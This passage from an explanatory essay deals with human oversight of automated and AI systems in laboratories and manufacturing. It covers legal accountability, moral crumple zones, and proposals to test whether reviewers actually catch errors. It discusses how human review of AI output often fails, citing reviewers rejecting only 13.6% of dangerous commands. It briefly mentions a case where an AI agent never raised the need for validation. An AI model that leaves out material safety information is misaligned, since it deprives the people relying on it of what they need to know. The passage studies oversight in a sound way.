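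These requirements are far easier to inspect than a general duty of effective oversight. An inspector can disconnect the supervisor's screen and see whether the vehicle stops. The rule also restricts what the supervisor can do, because a half-informed person can make things worse by steering. But it doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, so some machines could still go too long without help.

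The Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. A mobile robot that works permanently in a self-driving laboratory may therefore have to comply.

The Omnibus also affects how this Regulation fits with the AI Act. Under the deal that EU legislators reached in May 2026, machinery law would govern AI in machines, the AI Act would not apply directly, and the Commission could add requirements. Machine builders should check the amended text before planning around the August 2028 date in the table.

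### Oversight that protects the system

Ben Green, a researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes.

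Suppose software makes a serious mistake in 10% of its decisions, and a regulator permits it on the assumption that reviewers will catch nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 1% of decisions should then contain an uncaught mistake. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected, the figure would be 8.6%. The regulator might not have permitted the software without the promise of review, in which case relying on reviewers has made the public less safe.

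The policies Green studied concerned government decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. A factory often has better ways to find mistakes, such as weighing a vial or running a reference sample, and its interlocks still work if the reviewer misses something. His argument is therefore strongest for laboratory and factory work where human judgement is the only check, as it apparently was for the deviation ratings at Bhandari's client.

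In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Calling this an operator error is accurate but omits the role of the misleading light.

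When a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

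The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen to put one person alone in the car with a dull job that research suggested they would do badly. A laboratory does something similar if it makes one reviewer approve a hundred protocols a day and then treats a missed problem as the reviewer's personal failure.

### The case for naming a person

Someone should still be personally responsible. If Purolea's owner could have avoided responsibility because the AI agent never mentioned validation, every company would have a reason to know as little as possible about its own software. An AI agent also can't pay a fine or lose a licence. Drapeau likewise argues that people and software can share the work of drug manufacturing, but only a person can sign for it.

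The EU's rules on releasing medicines show how to give one person a fair share of responsibility. Before a batch goes on sale, a Qualified Person must certify that it meets the requirements. The law sets the education and experience this person needs. They can rely on other people's work, and they can block the release by refusing to certify the batch. The graduate student on call for the A-Lab would be in a much weaker position if a laboratory held them responsible for everything the robots did overnight.

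The law can also hold someone further from the machine responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodent-contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He had left sanitation to his staff. The Court held that he could be guilty because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem, though a defendant can argue that they were powerless to do so. This comes close to answering Elish's objection, because it places responsibility on those with control, who may include the people who set the staffing and the budget. FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner, although it hasn't accused the owner of a crime.

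Compensation is a separate matter, since the person at fault may be unable to pay. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even without proof of negligence. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a company whose AI controller wrecks its reactor will usually have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

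### Making organisations prove that oversight works

Green would keep oversight but require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of human oversight it proposes. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. A chemical company is unlikely to seek public approval for its control software, but a safety regulator or an insurer could ask it for the same evidence.

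Drapeau suggests that drug manufacturers test AI-assisted review the way they already test the filling of sterile vials. In the filling test, operators carry out the whole procedure with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. If microbes grow in the vials, the test has failed, even if the room and the equipment passed their own inspections. Each test of AI-assisted review would assess a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task. The reviewer might have to find an invented reference, or an altered fact while working under time pressure. A certificate for completing a course on AI wouldn't count as evidence that the reviewer can do this.

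This would take a lot of staff time if the software changed often. If a company's ten reviewers each took a test of 100 protocols, at five minutes per protocol, the testing would take about 83 hours. Repeating it after every monthly update would take about 1,000 hours a year, roughly half of one person's working time. The company could reduce this by keeping each version for longer, or by giving a short test after minor updates and the full one after major changes. It could also reasonably decide that the software isn't worth using for this task.

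A company that writes its own test has an incentive to make it easy. Regulators could counter this by supplying some of the faulty protocols themselves and keeping them secret until the day of the inspection. They could also request records of the last ten times a reviewer stopped work and ask those reviewers, without a manager present, what happened afterwards.
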